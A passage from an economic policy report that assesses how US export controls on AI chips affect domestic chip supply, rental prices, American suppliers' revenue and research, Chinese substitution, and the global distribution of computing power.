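The seller loses at most (1 − d)X sales, and fewer if it finds other customers abroad. Suppose it can resell 90% of 100,000 withheld chips, and 87% of those go to the United States, which was the American share of computing power outside China in the figures CNAS used. The displacement rate is then 0.9 × 0.87, or about 0.78. American users gain about 78,000 chips, buyers in other countries gain about 12,000, and the seller loses 10,000 sales instead of the 22,000 it would lose without those other buyers. Allies therefore gain some chips from a restriction on China, but they would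 lose chips under a rule that also put them behind American buyers.

### Are users at home short of chips?

In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years, as Thomas Howell recounts in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*. A year later, prices suggested a shortage.

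The hourly rent for a GPU is the best public sign of how hard chips are to get. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the rent for an H100 rose by 22% in the month ending September 7, 2026, four years after Nvidia launched the chip. Old processors normally get cheaper, but companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin chips were reportedly going back to the H100. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21% from October 1, according to Scott (2026).

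| Date in 2026 | H100, per hour | B200, per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $2.35 | $5.10 | One-year lease for the H100; hourly rent for the B200 |
| September 7 | $3.28 | $6.75 | Rents on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power |
| Mid-October | $2.74 | | Prices customers actually paid |
| Mid-October | $3.53 | | Median advertised price |
| November 28 | | $9.52 | An index of implied prices |

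The June figures come from 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), the October ones from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the November one from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). They use different measures, which may explain some of the apparent rise between rows. In the same week of October, advertised H100 rents were 29% above what customers paid. The increases within a single measure are better evidence, and most of them are large. But memory and electricity also cost more in 2026, and cloud companies may have passed some of that increase on to customers.

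Rental prices for chips reflect conditions for start-ups and researchers better than for Microsoft or Google, which own most of their chips or reserve them years ahead. A domestic shortage can therefore be severe for small users while the largest companies keep growing.

Evidence on delivery times is weaker. 中财网 cites an unnamed research report saying that a buyer of 1,000 GPUs faced a wait of 12 to 15 months and that all on-demand capacity had sold out. Making a chip takes about four months, so most of that wait would be time in the queue. The same report, which covers cloud companies in China and elsewhere, says delivery would slip to the second quarter of 2027. That was 9 to 12 months away.

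Nvidia's purchase commitments grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company commits this much only if it expects strong demand to last, but the figure doesn't count late orders or separate American customers from foreign ones.

There seems to be no published measure of how universities' access to chips changed during 2025 and 2026. In the 2024 survey, 85% of academic AI researchers had no cloud budget, which suggests that lack of money limited them more than the wait for Nvidia's chips. Higher rental prices make this worse. A $50,000 grant would buy about 18,200 H100 hours at October's transaction price, or about 5,300 B200 hours at November's price. Chips withheld from export would probably go to large cloud companies first, so a university would benefit only if rental prices fell or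 a public programme bought some of the chips.

### Do exports cause the shortage?

A shortage at home can have causes other than exports. The Institute for Progress (IFP) sets out three conditions for Chinese orders to take capacity from American customers. The conditions are that both sets of orders need at least one of the same inputs, that this input is scarce, and that the inputs used for China would otherwise have gone into chips for Americans. IFP thinks it highly likely that new H200s met all three in 2026, because every leading American AI chip competes with the H200 for wafers, memory or packaging.

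Chinese and American orders clearly competed for scarce inputs in 2026, when memory, advanced wafers and packaging were all in short supply and a lack of power was delaying only some sites. It is harder to show that the inputs used for China would otherwise have gone into American customers' chips, because freeing up one scarce input doesn't provide the others a chip needs.

One report suggests that Nvidia could move at least some capacity. In March 2026, the component seller IBS Electronics wrote in *Nvidia Halts H200 Production for China* that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to its Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia didn't confirm this. The two products also use different manufacturing processes, so TSMC could not simply have swapped H200 wafers for Rubin wafers, and Nvidia might have moved to Rubin anyway.

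The market researcher TechInsights argued in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (December 2025) that, with supply so tight, extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers", and that Nvidia could charge enough to cover the 25% American levy. It made this forecast before any H200s had shipped under the new policy.

Chip exports to China have so far been too small to explain much of the shortage. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026 came to $2.4 billion, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Even if American buyers would otherwise have taken all of those chips, cancelling the sales would have increased supply elsewhere by only about 2%. The rental price of a B200 was still rising in late November, after Nvidia had stopped the shipments. Larger exports could matter more, since TechInsights put unconstrained Chinese demand for the H200 at $40–50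 billion. Spread over a year, that would be roughly a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre sales at their October rate.

The displacement rate was probably close to zero for H200s already in stock at the end of 2025, and probably closer to 0.9 than to 0.1 for those made in 2026. Nobody has measured either rate, and exports to allies, which are much larger than those to China, have been studied even less. The rates can't be determined from prices, just as prices couldn't show how much of the 1988 memory shortage Japan's officials had caused.

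### What lost customers cost American suppliers

The most detailed evidence on lost sales comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of what happened to American suppliers when the US government put their Chinese customers on an export control list. It compares these suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry and years.

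In the 20 days after a listing, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what the wider market would predict. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers in the sample. That total measures what investors expected to lose, not missing sales.

Over the following three years, revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% compared with similar companies. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. The affected companies didn't significantly cut capital spending. The main results don't cover research.

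The suppliers also failed to replace their lost customers, so d in the calculation above was low. They broke off relations with Chinese companies that weren't on any list, perhaps because they feared these companies would resell the goods or be listed next. They gained no significant number of new customers in the United States or allied countries.

This result probably does not apply directly to advanced chips in 2026, because the share-price data run from 2010 to 2022 and cover many industries, most of which had no queue of waiting buyers. If Nvidia loses a Chinese customer now, it can probably sell the same memory and packaging in another product within months.

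The method could also overstate the damage. For the revenue comparison, the authors left out 17 of the 156 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. They report similar but noisier results with every case included. Suppliers to a company like Huawei may have differed from other exporters in ways that industry and size don't capture.

Later studies mostly find effects in the same direction. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that American suppliers' shares fell by 2.93% after a listing, while Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.48%. The paper covers largely the same events as the earlier work, so it adds little independent support for the American figure. But the rise in Chinese suppliers' shares suggests that investors expected some of the business to move to China.

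Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, use American customs records to study a different event, the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. Companies that sold the restricted goods also exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Russia's economic troubles at the time would have reduced sales there anyway, but they don't easily explain the fall in exports to other countries.

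Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, look at chips specifically. They used monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare products and destinations that American controls covered with ones they didn't. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%, about as much as an export tax of 4 to 7% would have. However, customs categories are too broad to distinguish AI processors from many other chips.

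### Does less revenue mean less research?

CSIS has published the main argument for a link between exports and innovation. Its *Balancing the Ledger* warns that Chinese companies are taking market share from American ones, and with it the revenue that pays for the next generation of technology. Howell applies this argument to the GAIN AI Act, which he says would slow American chipmakers' innovation over time if it deprived them of foreign revenue, capital and research partners. He adds that export controls have already made companies put effort into weaker chips for foreign markets, which he calls "innovation in reverse".

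The argument depends on two steps. The seller must be unable to find another buyer, and the lost income must have been going to pay for research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by a Washington think tank that wants few export controls, assumes both. It supposes that American companies lose all their chip sales to China, about $77 billion a year, and that they keep spending 17.7% of revenue on research:

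$77 billion × 17.7% ≈ $14 billion

This would be about a quarter of the industry's research spending in 2024. But the model covers every kind of chip, including memory and car chips, and assumes a complete break with China, which no government has ordered. It also assumes that foreign competitors take the lost sales and that American companies find no replacement buyers. If the same research share applied to the 100,000 chips in the earlier illustration, research spending would fall by up to about $480 million at a displacement rate of 0.1 and up to about $53 million at 0.9.

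Andreas Schumacher tested the link with company accounts in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*. He took the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares and used their statements to investors to decide which ones American controls had affected. He then compared the two years before each set of controls with the two years after:

| Controls | Change in research spending, affected companies | Change in research spending, other companies |
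|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | About +30% | About +30% |
| AI chips and equipment, 2022 | +68% | +27% |

After the Huawei listing, patent filings also rose slightly more at the affected companies. It was too early to count patents for the 2022 controls.

These figures don't show that controls encourage research, because the 2022 controls covered AI chips and the machines for making them, and the affected companies were the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Schumacher makes this point himself and mentions government subsidies as another possible cause. His results show only that affected companies could increase research spending despite the controls, and they might have increased it even more without them. In an undergraduate thesis, Compton applied more formal statistics to the same controls and found no significant effect on research spending or on the value of patents and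 similar assets, though the data may have been too noisy to detect one.

Other researchers have found harm. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that innovation fell among American suppliers of listed Chinese companies, according to Bonnet and colleagues. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports the same, though one of its measures values patents by share prices, which also fall after a listing for other reasons.

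*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, 2024) finds that after American sanctions in a field of technology, patents fell among American companies with Chinese collaborators and among Chinese companies with American ones. Breaking up joint research teams can hurt both sides even if neither side loses sales.

These results are compatible because an ordinary supplier that loses a big customer may cut back on innovation, while an AI chipmaker with more orders than it can fill has no need to. A small company that makes one specialised part for China probably has more reason to worry than Nvidia does.

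### Nvidia's losses and its growth

In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In May Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it another $8 billion in sales in the following quarter, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

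Nvidia's total revenue still more than doubled, from $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to $115.8 billion a year later. The company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, without assuming any sales of data-centre processors to China. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia also expected revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028.

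Nvidia's spending is better evidence than its growth of whether lost sales limit its research. Nvidia reported that its operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% from a year earlier to $9.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026. It returned about three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders in the same quarter. It would therefore be hard to argue that Nvidia was cutting research for lack of money, and an extra $8 billion of sales to China might well have gone mostly to shareholders.

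This evidence comes from one very profitable company, Nvidia, during an exceptional boom, and nobody knows how much it would have grown with free access to China. More Chinese customers would also benefit Nvidia beyond the revenue, because they write software for its chips and find faults in them. The argument about revenue could become stronger if AI spending fell, because Nvidia would then have spare capacity, the displacement rate would drop, and losing access to China would reduce its total sales.

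Marco Macchiavelli, Matteo Crosignani's co-author, debated these costs with a defender of export controls in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*. The defender accepts that controls reduce profits but argues that American companies' position relative to their competitors matters more. In the defender's view, the main danger is that foreign companies step in and help China reach the frontier sooner, creating a stronger competitor. It is therefore important to know what buyers do when they are denied access.

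### Do denied buyers switch suppliers or build their own?

When the United States tightened controls on chips and chipmaking machines, other countries' exports of those machines to China rose by 66%, or roughly $11 billion a year, according to Bonnet and colleagues. European exports more than doubled. The US controls may not explain the whole increase, since Chinese companies may also have been stocking up before the Dutch and Japanese governments added their own controls, and China was already building many factories for older kinds of chip.

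Chips were harder to replace. Other countries' chip exports to China rose at first but declined after about eight months. No foreign company could offer a close equivalent to Nvidia's processors that was free of American technology.

Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. However, the number of suppliers does not measure the quality of what they supply, since a company that replaces an American processor with a slower Chinese one still has the same number of suppliers.

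The best evidence on whether denied buyers innovate more comes from an earlier episode. In 2006 the United States drafted a rule to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses. It removed 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had been importing the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the ones that escaped:

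- Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%, and imports from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss.
- Research spending rose by 49% and patent applications by 41%.
- Among the importers' Chinese suppliers, patents related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled.

The comparison is unusually good because both groups imported goods that officials had considered restricting. It is still imperfect, since officials chose the 18 partly because they mattered less to the military or were easy to buy elsewhere. Chinese industrial policy may also have favoured the technologies that worried the Pentagon. Patents vary greatly in value, and a company that files more of them has not necessarily caught up.

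*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) finds that controls also do considerable damage. The study, by researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compares Chinese companies listed under the controls with unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but on average it didn't put companies out of business. Some of the apparent decline may be business that owners moved to new, unlisted companies, which the data don't capture. These results don't contradict the findings on patents, because a company can do more research and still shrink.

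Evidence on AI chips themselves is more recent and less rigorous. TrendForce (2025) projected that Chinese products would make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, despite shortages of wafers and memory. R Street, a free-market think tank, says that China's use of domestic chipmaking equipment rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and that American export controls caused the increase. R Street gives the controls too much credit. They must have helped, but China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022.

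The Chinese substitutes remain weaker than Nvidia's chips, whereas India's PARAM supercomputer was more powerful than the Cray that Washington had offered. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. DeepSeek trained its own V3 and R1 models on the H800, an Nvidia chip made to comply with earlier export rules, and wrote software that got more out of it.

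### How computing power is divided among countries

CNAS's estimate of the H200 cap relied on Epoch AI's count of AI supercomputers, which is also the best available guide to where computing power is. In early 2025 the shares were:

| Location | Share of counted computing power |
|---|---|
| United States | 74.4% |
| China | 14.1% |
| All other countries | 11.5% |

Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. American companies announce their clusters more readily than Chinese companies do, so the estimated American share may be too high. The count also predates most of the Gulf projects and the H200 shipments to China.

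A data centre in one country can be controlled by a company from another. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment. Investment only roughly tracks computing power because it includes land, buildings and data centres with few AI chips. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, many users in allied countries depend on American companies for access to chips that are already in their own countries.

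Future exports could considerably change the balance of computing power between the United States and China. In a separate analysis of the H200, IFP estimated that with unrestricted exports of the chip, the United States would gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. The result depends on Chinese demand and on how widely developers use 4-bit numbers, which newer Nvidia chips process much faster than the H200. The lower figure assumes that China imports far more H200s than its government has allowed so far.

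The United States built its lead without any law giving its companies priority access to Nvidia's chips. Earlier export controls on China had helped, but most allies could buy chips freely and still had far fewer. American cloud companies had ordered more chips than anyone else, and had ordered them earlier. Guaranteed access would do little for Europe and Japan without companies or governments willing to spend on a similar scale.
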